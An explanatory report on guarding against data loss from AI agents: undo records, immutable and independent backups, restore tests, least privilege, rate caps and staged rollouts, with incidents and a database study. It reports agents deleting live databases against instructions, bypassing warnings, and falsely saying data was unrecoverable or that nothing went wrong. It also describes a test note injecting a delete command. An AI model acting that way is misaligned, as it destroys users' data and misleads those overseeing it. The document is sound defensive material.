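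STRATUS keeps a record for each setting it changes, so it doesn't have to roll back the whole system. It lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, so they can't overwrite each other's work. But a human engineer could still edit the same setting during a repair, and the undo might then erase that edit.

Discarding an agent's staged changes can't erase anyone else's work, since the changes never reached the real system. Committing them can still cause a conflict. If the agent edits a copy of a contract at 10:00 and a colleague edits the real contract at 11:00, committing the agent's version at noon could overwrite the colleague's changes. YoloFS gives each agent a separate view of the files but leaves other tools to merge conflicting edits. The user should therefore check before committing whether any of the real files have changed since the agent started.

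### Undo steps written by the agent

An agent can write commands to reverse its own mistake, but the misunderstanding that caused the mistake may also affect the repair. One developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 project files through folder links. If the agent wrote a repair still assuming that its script had affected only the test copy, the repair would rebuild that copy and leave the project damaged.

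A record made automatically at the time of a change doesn't depend on the agent understanding what it changed. YoloFS saves the old version of every file that a command overwrites, including files the agent didn't know the command would touch. STRATUS also records the earlier settings as it makes changes. SagaLLM relies more on a model's understanding, because its repair depends on a language model choosing the right compensating call.

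The YoloFS and AgentRewind tests show that an agent can usefully decide when to undo. It is safer to let the agent request a rollback while other software saves and restores the earlier states. The agent should also be unable to delete saved states, and each rollback should be reversible in case the agent picks the wrong state.

Some repairs, such as cancelling a hotel room, can't work this way because they happen in somebody else's system. A developer can write the reversal for these in advance and test it on a real booking. People can inspect POLAR's list of reversals, which is an advantage over a repair that a model improvises, but the list may still be wrong if nobody has tested it.

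### The Replit rollback

In July 2025, the AI agent on the online software-building platform Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes.

Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then said a rollback was impossible because Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

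The agent could delete the database, but it may not have been able to see what Replit had saved, because a platform can keep checkpoints that its agent has no tool to list. A model in that position may still give a confident answer about backups, since it can write a plausible one without checking. One case can't show how often this happens, but Zhong and colleagues collected other examples. In one report, an agent made up recovery steps. In another, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward stated that no problems had occurred.

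A false statement that data is lost can turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one. If a Railway customer believed it for two days, the 48-hour recovery window would close. A user who started rebuilding the database might overwrite data that was still retrievable. An agent can also cause permanent loss by wrongly saying that a deletion can be undone, if the user approves the deletion for that reason.

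Whoever is responsible for the data should ask the agent what it did, but should also check the platform's own list of checkpoints and contact the provider before concluding that the data is lost. The agent should stop making changes in the meantime. It is safest to restore into a separate copy first, so that a failed attempt doesn't destroy the remaining data. An operator who has practised restoring beforehand will know whether the rollback covers the database without relying on the agent.

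## Immutable and independently stored backups

Checkpoints, deletion markers and undo logs are usually stored on the same system as the live data, so one failure can destroy them along with the data. A backup protects against this only if the operator keeps it where the same failure can't reach it.

### Copies that people mistake for backups

A backup is a separate copy of data that someone can load back into the application after a loss. People often mistake replicas, snapshots and archives for backups. Suppose an agent deletes a car rental company's bookings at 14:05:

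| Copy | After the deletion | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Repeats the deletion within moments | Taking over from a broken server |
| Snapshot tied to the original | Still holds the bookings, but disappears if someone deletes the whole database | Returning quickly to a recent state |
| Archive | Holds old bookings, perhaps in a form the application can't load | Audits and legal requests |
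| Backup | Holds the bookings as they stood at the last copy | Putting the application back into service |

An ordinary replica copies mistakes too, so Google rejects some teams' claim that replication is better than a backup.

Snapshots work well as long as they survive. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models tasks on the databases of an invented shop. One database program, Cassandra, automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. With its standard settings, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 runs, and the snapshots restored them every time. However, the researchers started each recovery seconds after the mistake, and the agents could send only database statements, so they could not reach the snapshot files directly.

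An archive can be slow to retrieve because nobody needs it urgently. In Google's example, a company moves its financial logs to another site each month and keeps them for seven years. Retrieving them may take a week, which is acceptable for a month-long audit but too slow for a rental business that needs its data to serve customers at the counter.

Exporting the database to an ordinary file creates a copy that a mistaken database command doesn't touch. If the file is on the same disks as the database, though, a filesystem fault can destroy both. Google's rule is that protecting against a failure in one layer requires copies that use different components in that layer. The company still keeps tapes for this reason, since a bug in the software that controls disks is unlikely to affect a tape drive.

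The safer copies tend to be older. In Google's example, a replica receives a change within seconds, an export takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the filesystem takes hours. A company needs more than one kind of copy to lose little data in a small accident and still survive a large one.

### Why independence matters more than the number of copies

An immutable backup is a copy that no ordinary account can alter or delete before a preset date. An independent backup is a copy that no single credential, account, software fault or site failure can destroy together with the original. A backup can have either property without the other.

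Suppose the rental company locks its nightly backups for 30 days but keeps them in the same data centre as the live database. The backups are immutable, so an agent can't delete them, but they aren't independent, because a fire could destroy them along with the database. Now suppose an employee copies the database every week to another provider, using a login that works nowhere else. That copy is independent because no single failure destroys both it and the database. It isn't immutable, though, because the employee could delete it while tidying up, and the company might not find out until the database fails a month later.

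The value of independence is easy to calculate. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its data and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing each one. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that about half of each copy's risk comes from one shared credential, which has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of deleting everything. With *n* copies, the chance of losing them all is

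*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

where *c* is the risk from the shared credential and *q* is each copy's remaining risk, here also about 0.5 per cent.

| Number of copies | Yearly chance of losing all, if independent | Yearly chance of losing all, with the shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.503% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50001% |

With the shared credential, the risk of losing both copies is about 50 times higher, and adding a third copy barely reduces that risk. If the company instead cut the shared risk to 0.05 per cent, while each copy's total risk stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of losing both copies would fall to about 0.06 per cent.

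In practice, backups are never perfectly independent. The same staff manage them, often with the same software, so a table the staff forget will be missing from every copy.

The popular 3-2-1 backup rule calls for at least three copies on two devices, with one copy offsite. James L, in *Offline backups in an online world*, a post for the NCSC, points out that the rule allows all the copies to be online at once. The NCSC had seen many cases in which ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, also encrypted the USB and network drives that held the backups. James L therefore adds that at least one backup must be offline at any given time.

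The owner of cloud storage can't unplug it but can set it to refuse connections except while a backup is running. The device that makes the backups should have no valid credentials the rest of the time. If the store accepts connections only between 02:00 and 02:30, an agent that goes wrong at 14:00 can't reach it.

Backups' independence also depends on whether the live server sends the data or a separate system fetches it. If the live server sends its data to the backup store, it holds a credential for the store, which an agent working on the server may find. James L suggests allowing this credential only to add new data, so that it can't overwrite old backups. Alternatively, a separate backup system can log in to the live server and fetch the data, so the live server holds no credential for the backups. But anyone who takes over the backup system can then read all the company's data.

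### Locks on cloud storage

A credential that can only add data stops its user from deleting backups, but an administrator with a different credential can still delete them. Write-once storage puts the restriction on the data itself, so it applies to other accounts too.

AWS's storage service S3 offers immutable storage through a feature called Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, ordinary accounts can't delete a locked file before the lock expires, but an account with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode, no account can delete the file or shorten the lock, though the lock can be extended. This restriction applies even to the root user, which otherwise has full control of the customer's AWS account.

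Governance mode protects against an agent with limited permissions. It protects much less if the agent finds an administrator's credential, because an account with full permissions can lift the lock. For a worst-case guarantee, at least one backup should be in compliance mode.

A backup locked in compliance mode still depends on the AWS account that holds it. According to AWS's documentation, deleting the account destroys locked files before their locks expire. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the locked backups in a second account that neither the agent nor the staff who run the live system can close.

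An S3 lock protects one version of a file. If an agent uploads an empty file under the same name, S3 stores it as a newer version and keeps the locked one. Software that fetches the latest version will get the empty file, so whoever restores the data must know to choose the locked version.

Setting a lock can itself be an irreversible mistake. If an agent locked 10 terabytes in compliance mode for ten years instead of ten days, the storage would cost about $27,600 at $23 per terabyte a month, and the only way to delete the data early would be to close the account. An agent should therefore not be able to choose the length of a lock. Engineers can test a new retention policy in governance mode, where they can still correct it.

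The NCSC accepts that companies can't keep backups forever, and advises them to decide in advance how long to keep each kind of data. For example, it suggests keeping daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year, which is about 42 copies. If an agent damages some records and nobody notices for 100 days, all the daily backups will contain the damage, but the company can restore the records from a monthly backup made at most about a month before the damage.

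### Five attacks on backups

The NCSC's principles for cloud backups start from what an attacker would do to prevent a recovery. Each of the five principles answers one kind of attack:

| Attack | Recommended defence |
|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite the backups | Block such requests until a date set in advance, or use soft deletion, a delay or out-of-band approval |
| Lock the owner out | Agree on a way to reach the backups without any of the company's own systems |
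| Flood the store with corrupt copies | Keep backups for a fixed time, keep earlier versions and test restores |
| Destroy the encryption key | Keep a copy of the key offline |
| Change settings unnoticed | Send alerts and require extra authorisation for major changes |

An attacker can block access to backups without deleting them by disabling every account that can open them. An agent could do the same by mistake. If someone asks it to remove unused accounts, it may well remove an emergency account that nobody has used for a year. The NCSC suggests giving the backups' owner a separate device or account, or a passphrase that the owner keeps on paper and reads to the provider by telephone. The backup service should also refuse any permission change that would leave a single account in control.

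Flooding works against stores that keep a fixed number of backups, which is a common setting. Suppose a store keeps the latest 30 and normally receives one a day. An attacker who has encrypted the live data can start 30 backups in an hour, and each one replaces a good copy. If the store instead keeps every backup for 30 days, the good copies remain until they reach that age. The company still has to notice the problem within 30 days or keep some backups for longer.

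The NCSC suggests printing the master encryption key as text or a QR code and putting the paper in a safe. A command can't delete the printed copy, but someone has to print a new one whenever the key changes, and anyone who photographs it may be able to read the backups.

Changes to settings are the hardest of these problems to see, because the system keeps working normally. If an agent trying to cut storage costs switches off the nightly backup on 1 March and the database fails on 1 June, the newest backup is three months old. The NCSC wants the service to send an alert when backups stop, or when somebody changes the encryption policy or an administrator's details. A backup job that isn't running can't report that it has stopped, so a separate program has to check that a new backup has arrived.

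### Backups that an agent could reach

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches online data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he describes how an agent deleted the live database of its course platform on 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

The platform ran on AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer when he changed machines. When the agent, Claude Code, used Terraform to set up a new website, Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

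Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev saw the command and let it run because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove what Terraform had created.

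The command also deleted the automated snapshots. AWS's list of events still showed a backup from 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to the AWS bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With different state files and credentials for each project, a command to destroy the website could not have deleted the students' work.

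Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in S3 that keep earlier versions of each file. These would survive another `terraform destroy`. But if they are in the same AWS account as the database, an administrator's credential could still be used to delete the database and every version of the copies. Locking the copies and moving them to another account would remove most of this risk.

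Agents also delete backups because they look like clutter. In one task, Kaya and colleagues listed the five tables that a shop's application used and told the agent to remove anything else. A full backup copy of the orders table was not on the list. The agents destroyed protected records in more than 80 per cent of the runs of this task on the database programs PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite.

Across all tasks and nine database programs, agents with standard permissions caused permanent losses in 392 runs. In 215 of these, only the backup copy was lost, which nobody would notice in daily use because the original orders were still there. Of the 215, 154 came from the tidying task and 61 from a task to free up disk space. The models were small, mostly 8 to 12 billion parameters, and a stronger model might ask before deleting a table called `orders_backup`. In the tidying task, though, the agents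 did what they had been told, so the mistake was partly in the instruction.

In a second test, which involved no AI model, the same researchers used scripts to make typical mistakes in four database programs and then tried to recover the data. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and program caused permanent loss. With the minimum backup that each program's maker recommends, none did. This result mainly confirms that the makers' instructions work. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so no newer data was at risk, and the scripts didn't attack the backups.

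One of the scripted mistakes in the test created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore brought back the shop's data but left this account in place, because the backup covered only the application's own databases. After an incident, someone should therefore check the list of accounts separately, or an intruder may still be able to log in.

In July 2026, a developer lost the live database of a personal website, as Antipov reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The agent, Claude Opus 5, had direct access to the database and permission to run commands. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the address of the live database instead.

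The command wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild them from an outdated description. Two tables, one of which held blog posts, didn't come back even as empty tables because the description predated them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other places where it happened to survive, but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. Because nobody planned these scattered copies together, such copies are often independent but seldom complete or consistent with each other.

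### Backups that failed when someone needed them

On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer was trying to repair replication between two database servers. Replication had fallen behind under heavy load and then stopped, according to BYU SE's short summary, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*. The engineer meant to empty the data folder on the secondary server but ran the command on the primary. According to GitLab's first report, the engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left.

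GitLab's scheduled snapshots ran every 24 hours. By luck, the same engineer had taken one by hand about six hours earlier, for unrelated work. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the company permanently lost the changes made between 17:20 and midnight, which affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the extra snapshot, it could have lost most of a day's changes.

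Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017*, a secondary account, counts five backup and replication mechanisms at GitLab, none of which had worked. It explains that the daily exports had been producing empty files because the export program and the database were different versions. Trying to restore one of the exports would have revealed the problem.

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due in November, because the finished edit had been deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim by sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4 investigated and blamed human error. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also says in Priestley (2026), *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish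 reality TV series*, that a backup had failed.

TV4's finding comes from a named person and an investigation, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so the case shouldn't count as an AI incident without further evidence. The failed backup would have had the same effect whether or not an AI was responsible. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the season, but the launch moved to 2027. Raw material is a useful last resort, but recovering from it can take months.

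### Restore tests

A restore test loads a backup into a separate system and checks that the result works. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging the test by the recovery time, the recovery point and whether the data is intact. It also recommends running the whole application on the restored data, since a database is of little use if the application can't open it.

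Google's recovery of Gmail in 2011 shows the value of practice. Late on Sunday 27 February, several failures coincided, and Gmail lost a significant amount of its users' data. Gmail's internal recovery methods weren't enough, so the engineers turned to offline tape backups. They had never used the tapes for a large restore of live customer data, but they had simulated one many times, so they could predict how long it would take. They recovered more than 99 per cent of the data before the predicted time and restored all of the accounts within a few hours of it. Google still cites the four-day outage as perhaps too long, and has since used 24 hours as its starting point for the limit on such outages.

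Even a rehearsed restore can run late. Google held a company-wide recovery exercise only weeks before it recovered the deleted Google Music tracks in 2012. The engineers asked an outside storage company for 5,337 tapes, but the first delivery left out 1,862 of them, and 17 tapes were bad. The recovery took longer than the estimated two days. The bad tapes caused a delay but no data loss, because Google had written the backups with enough redundancy to reconstruct missing parts.

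Grigorev now tests a restore every night. AWS makes its automated backup at 2 a.m. About an hour later, a small program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then counts the rows in one table. If the count succeeds, the program stops the new database but keeps it until the next night, so a recent copy is always ready to start.

Counting rows would catch a completely empty backup, like GitLab's exports. It wouldn't show that an agent had set every price to zero, or that another table was missing. A fuller test could check several things:

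| Check on the restored copy | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The main tables contain rows | The backup is empty |
| The newest booking is less than a day old | The backups stopped some time ago |
| Row counts and totals are close to yesterday's | Records have disappeared or changed |
| A test user can log in and make a booking | A key, setting or program is missing |
| An engineer can do all this with only the emergency credentials | The restore depends on the account it is supposed to replace |

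The last check is easy to forget because tests normally run while everything else works. If the password for the backup store is in a password manager that runs on the same servers as the database, a routine test will succeed, but a real recovery after losing those servers will fail.

How often backups are tested determines how long a broken one can go unnoticed. If a backup is equally likely to break on any day, a test every 30 days finds the problem after 15 days on average and 30 at worst. A nightly test finds it within a day. Google recommends automating the tests and running them continuously, since staff tend to neglect tests they have to run by hand.

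A restored copy also needs to be isolated from external systems. It contains real customer data and possibly unsent messages. If the application starts with a working connection to the email and payment services, it may send old reminders or charge cards again.

### Erasing a person from a locked backup

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart give people the right to have their personal data erased in many situations. A company must act without undue delay and normally respond within a month. If it has locked its backups for a year, it can't delete one person's data from them until the lock expires.

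The right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the company to keep the data. A rental company may have to keep its invoices for several years, even if the customer wants them deleted. This rarely justifies keeping the customer's other data in the backup, such as messages or location history.

In its guidance, Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may stay in backups until the company's normal schedule overwrites them. Until then, the company must put the data "beyond use", meaning that it doesn't use the backup for any other purpose, and must tell the person clearly what will happen to the data. Denmark's regulator is stricter and expects companies to erase the data from backups too if this is technically possible. If it isn't, they must erase the data again after any restore.

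Neither position lets a company lock personal data for as long as it likes. A regulator could object that erasure is impossible only because the company chose to lock the data. A 30-day lock is easier to defend than a ten-year one, because the company can justify it by the time it needs to notice an attack or a mistake.

Even with short locks, restoring a backup can bring back erased data. Suppose a customer asks for erasure on 10 March, and on 20 March the company restores a backup from 1 March, which puts the customer back in the database. The company therefore needs to keep a list of erasures and reapply them after each restore. It has to store this list outside the backed-up database, or the restore will roll back the list too. The list should contain as little as possible, such as a customer number and a date.

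Companies that need long locks can use a technique called crypto-shredding, which gives each person a separate encryption key. It works like this:

1. When a customer signs up, the system creates a key for that customer and stores it in a separate key table.
2. It encrypts the customer's personal data with this key before writing the data anywhere, so every backup contains only the encrypted form.
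3. When the customer asks for erasure, the system deletes the key.
4. The encrypted data remains in the locked backups, but nobody can read it once every copy of the key is gone.

The French regulator, CNIL, considered a similar case in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, which nobody can edit either. It wrote that making data practically inaccessible, for instance by deleting a key, comes close to the effects of erasure, but it did not call the two equivalent. Encryption may also weaken over the decades, so a backup that nobody can read today might become readable later.

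Crypto-shredding moves the conflict from the data to the keys. If the company locks its backups of the key table for a year, it still can't erase anyone's data for a year. If it keeps no backups of the table, an agent that deletes the table makes every customer's data unreadable in the live system and all the backups.

One compromise is to lock the data backups for a year and the key backups for only 14 days, in a separate account. A deleted key then disappears after two weeks, which is within the usual one-month deadline. If an agent deletes the whole key table, the company has 14 days to notice and restore it, and it should notice almost immediately because no customer record would open. The system should also confirm that a new customer's key is backed up before saving any data under it. Otherwise, customers who signed up after the last key backup would permanently lose their data if the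 key table were deleted.

The company can still follow the NCSC's advice to keep a master key on paper. It encrypts every customer's key with the master key and prints only the master key. The company can use the printout to decrypt the key table in an emergency, but it can't recover a customer's key after erasing it, because the printout contains no customer keys.

The method works only if no unencrypted copy of the personal data is kept long-term anywhere else. Search indexes, error logs and exported spreadsheets often contain names and addresses, and deleting the key does not erase these. Some data also belongs to more than one person. If two customers exchanged messages, erasing one customer's key must not destroy the other's copy of the conversation, so developers have to decide in advance whose key protects which part.

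## Limits on what one action or one run can reach

Restoring a large database from a backup can take hours, and a backup can't undo the leak of a secret, so operators also try to limit how much damage an agent can do.

Blast radius is the set of things that one action or one credential can damage. If an agent at a car rental company deletes booking 1042, the action's blast radius is one booking. But if the agent's account can delete anything in the database, the credential's blast radius is the whole database. A worst-case guarantee has to use the credential's blast radius, because the agent's next command could be anything the credential allows. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce the blast radius, which depends on what the agent can do.

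Limiting what an agent can reach limits the damage it can do, but doesn't make that damage recoverable. If an agent can reach only one branch's bookings, the other branches' bookings are safe from it, but that branch's bookings still need a backup.

### Credentials

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. An agent that tells customers when their rental starts needs permission to read the bookings table. If it also changes return dates, it needs permission to update the return date column, but it still doesn't need permission to delete anything.

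Permission systems don't always offer such fine distinctions. PocketOS's token for managing web domains could also delete volumes. Kaya and colleagues note that MongoDB's standard role for reading and writing data also lets an account drop whole collections of records, so an administrator who wants to prevent this has to create a custom role. In Cassandra, a single permission covers both changing one row and emptying the table.

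Giving a credential a short lifetime limits when it can be used. If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file the next day can't use it. Expiry gives little protection against an agent that holds a token that is still valid, because deleting a database may take only a few seconds.

Agents need separate accounts for live and test systems because they confuse the two. In one of Kaya and colleagues' setups, the database program Valkey held live data in database 0 and test data in database 1, and the agent's login could reach both. The instructions specified which was which, but every new connection started in database 0. In 23 trials, an agent working on the test data emptied the live database because it hadn't switched to database 1 first. In another 15 trials, the agent used a command that empties every database on the server. An account restricted to database 1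 could not have emptied the live database in either case.

### Partitions

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer was investigating why the billing system for the storage service S3 was slow. The engineer ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the extra servers supported S3's index, which records where every stored object is, and the system that allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. S3 in that region, Northern Virginia, took more than four hours after the command to return to normal.

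The restart took longer than AWS expected because S3 had grown enormously and nobody had fully restarted these systems in the larger regions for years. AWS's remedy is to divide services into small partitions, which it calls cells. If a service spreads its customers evenly over 20 cells, a command that can reach only one cell affects 5 per cent of customers. Engineers can also practise restarting a cell, which is hard to do with an entire service that many customers are using. AWS had planned to divide the index into smaller cells later that year, but started immediately after the outage.

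Anything the partitions share can still fail for all of them at once. If one administrator's credential works in all 20 cells, its blast radius is the whole service. Shared dependencies can also be hard to spot in advance. For the first two hours of the outage, AWS couldn't update its public status page because the program for editing it depended on S3.

### Gradual rollout

A gradual rollout applies a change to a few machines or records first and continues only if they stay healthy. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on other companies' computers, released a file of new detection rules for Windows machines without a gradual rollout. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

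CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of the new rules, which examined 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the 21st, the software went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The tests had missed this because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never had to read it. A separate program that checked new rules was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

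CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release its detection rules in stages. It classed them as configuration data and designed them to respond quickly to new threats. Speed matters for such rules, but a brief trial on a few machines would have delayed them very little.

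CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group, called a canary, and then to progressively larger groups of machines. After each step, it waits and collects measurements, and it can roll the rules back if something is wrong. If the first group had contained 0.1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines, the faulty file would have crashed about 8,500 of them.

Stopping a rollout doesn't repair the machines that already have the change. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

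An agent's work can follow the same pattern. To reformat 200,000 customers' phone numbers, an agent could change 100, wait for a check, change another 2,000 and wait again before doing the rest. An error in the first batch would affect 0.05 per cent of customers. But each wait has to be long enough for the damage to show. The CrowdStrike crash was obvious almost at once, whereas a wrong phone number may go unnoticed until somebody tries to call it, so a program should compare the old and new numbers before the next batch starts.

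### Caps on amount and rate

After the S3 outage, AWS also changed the tool that had removed the servers. The tool now removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave a part of the service below its minimum capacity. The slower pace gives people time to notice a mistake, and the minimum still applies if nobody does, however many times someone runs the command.

With a cap on the rate, the worst case is easy to calculate:

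loss ≤ maximum rate × time until someone stops the agent

If an agent can delete at most 500 rows a minute and someone notices and stops it within 20 minutes, it can delete at most 10,000 rows. Halving either the deletion rate or the time taken to notice and stop the agent halves the maximum loss.

The cap has to count rows rather than commands, because a single `DROP TABLE` can destroy millions of rows. One way to enforce it is to give the agent's account no direct permission to delete. Instead, the agent calls a small program inside the database, which works like this:

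1. It counts the rows that match the agent's request.
2. It adds the rows that the agent has deleted in the past minute.
3. If the total is over 500, it refuses the request and sends an alert.
4. Otherwise, it deletes the rows and records the number in a table that the agent can't edit.

Deleting items one at a time can limit the damage from a mistake by giving people time to stop it, as an outage at Cloudflare shows. Cloudflare carries internet traffic for its customers, some of whom use their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes. On 20 February 2026, the company started a new task to delete the prefixes that customers had asked it to remove. The task's request for the list had an empty value in one field, so the server returned every customer prefix, and the task began deleting them one after another (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). When an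 engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes were offline.

That is about 22 a minute. At that pace, deleting all the prefixes would have taken over three hours. Nobody had chosen the pace as a safety limit, but it saved three-quarters of the prefixes.

The first engineers joined 17 minutes after the deletions began. If the pace was steady, the faulty task had deleted about 370 prefixes by then, and it deleted about 730 more in the 33 minutes engineers took to find and stop it. The time in the formula therefore has to include finding the cause. A switch that suspends all automated changes at once can shorten that time, because operators can stop the deletions before they look for the cause.

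Repairing the damage took more than four additional hours. Many customers could put their prefixes back online themselves, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, which Cloudflare's engineers had to restore.

Cloudflare's planned remedy is a circuit breaker, which automatically stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. A limit of 50 deletions an hour would have stopped the faulty task in under three minutes. The task was part of a programme called "Fail Small", which replaced risky manual steps with safer automated ones. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company completed the programme in May.

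Caps slow down legitimate work too. At 500 rows a minute, deleting a million old records takes more than 33 hours. A person can raise the cap for a particular job, preferably for a named set of rows and a limited time. A cap that staff raise every week out of habit gives little protection.

A cap on the number of rows changed also treats every row as equally important. A single row may hold the tax rate for every invoice, so changing it can do more harm than deleting 10,000 old log entries. Tables with rows like this need a much lower cap or a person's approval for each change.

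### Removing the command

Developers can also remove a dangerous command from the tool the agent uses. Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, did this in version 8. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, which Prisma published in July, that warnings don't work because agents bypass them to finish their task. The error message often includes instructions for doing so. In one case, a developer asked an agent to add a field to a database, and the agent dropped 87 tables. The settings file pointed to the live database, and the tool's message included a flag for ignoring data-loss warnings.

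| How earlier versions could destroy data | What Prisma 8 does |
|---|---|
| A reset command emptied the database | Has no reset command |
| One flag accepted any loss of data | Lists each deletion, and the user can accept only those on the list |
| Planning a change used a "shadow" database, which Prisma emptied first | Compares two descriptions of the database without connecting to one |
| A prepared change could run on the wrong database | Refuses unless the database is at the exact version the change starts from |

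To show the danger of the shadow database, Madden cites a developer who in late July 2026 found every table in a live database empty, ten minutes into an agent session. Prisma 8 does not use a shadow database, so nobody can configure the wrong address for one.

An agent using Prisma 8 can still drop tables by deleting them from the project's description of the database and then applying the change. Madden argues that a reviewer would see the deletion in the description, but that helps only if the review happens before the agent applies the change.

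Developers can also have Prisma 8 reject any delete command that has no condition. This catches `DELETE FROM bookings`, a common way to empty a table by mistake. The check would presumably still allow `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id > 0`, which also empties the table if every `id` is positive.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database password from connecting directly and running whatever it likes. Prisma 8 therefore makes some mistakes impossible inside Prisma but does not limit the damage an agent can do with the password. The company plans a service that makes the changes on the agent's behalf and takes a backup immediately beforehand. This would be a stronger protection, because the agent would hold only a token for requesting changes instead of the password. Madden gives no figures on whether agents lose less data with version 8.

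### Least privilege on nine databases

Kaya and colleagues measured what least privilege prevents. They registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before running the main experiment, and divided the study into two parts.

In the first part, the researchers used scripts instead of AI to make 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or changing every price. They ran each mistake on whichever of PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite it applied to. In this test, the makers' minimum backups undid every loss of protected rows.

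The researchers then compared two ways of preventing the mistakes. The first was a restricted account that could read, add, change and delete rows but not alter the database's structure. The second was a denylist, a filter that blocks commands containing dangerous patterns. SQLite has no user accounts, so this comparison covers the other three programs. Each case in the table pairs one mistake with one program where it caused permanent loss with an ordinary account, no filter and no backup.

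| Type of mistake | Cases | Restricted account prevented | Denylist prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Altering a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Running a test clean-up on live data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording a command to evade the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted account did poorly against mass deletions and changes because applications need permission to delete and change rows. The denylist appears to do better on these, but the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes it was tested on in the same week. Neither method stopped a test clean-up from running on live data, because the commands are ordinary and only the target is wrong.

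In the second part, six small open-weight models worked as agents on nine database programs in 9,468 trials. An agent had up to 15 turns per task, in which it could send commands, list the database's contents and write a report. Most tasks had a hidden hazard. One task, for example, was to free up disk space. Another was to summarise support notes, one of which told AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders.

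The researchers marked every fiftieth row as protected. They counted a permanent loss if a protected row disappeared, or changed in a way the task didn't require, and the database's own features couldn't restore it. The main results cover four of the models, with 432 trials on each program for each type of account, except for one ClickHouse trial with the standard account that dropped out. More than half of the losses with standard accounts affected only a backup copy of the orders table, so the last two columns count the trials that lost original rows.

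| Database program | Any loss, standard account | Any loss, restricted account | Original rows lost, standard account | Original rows lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
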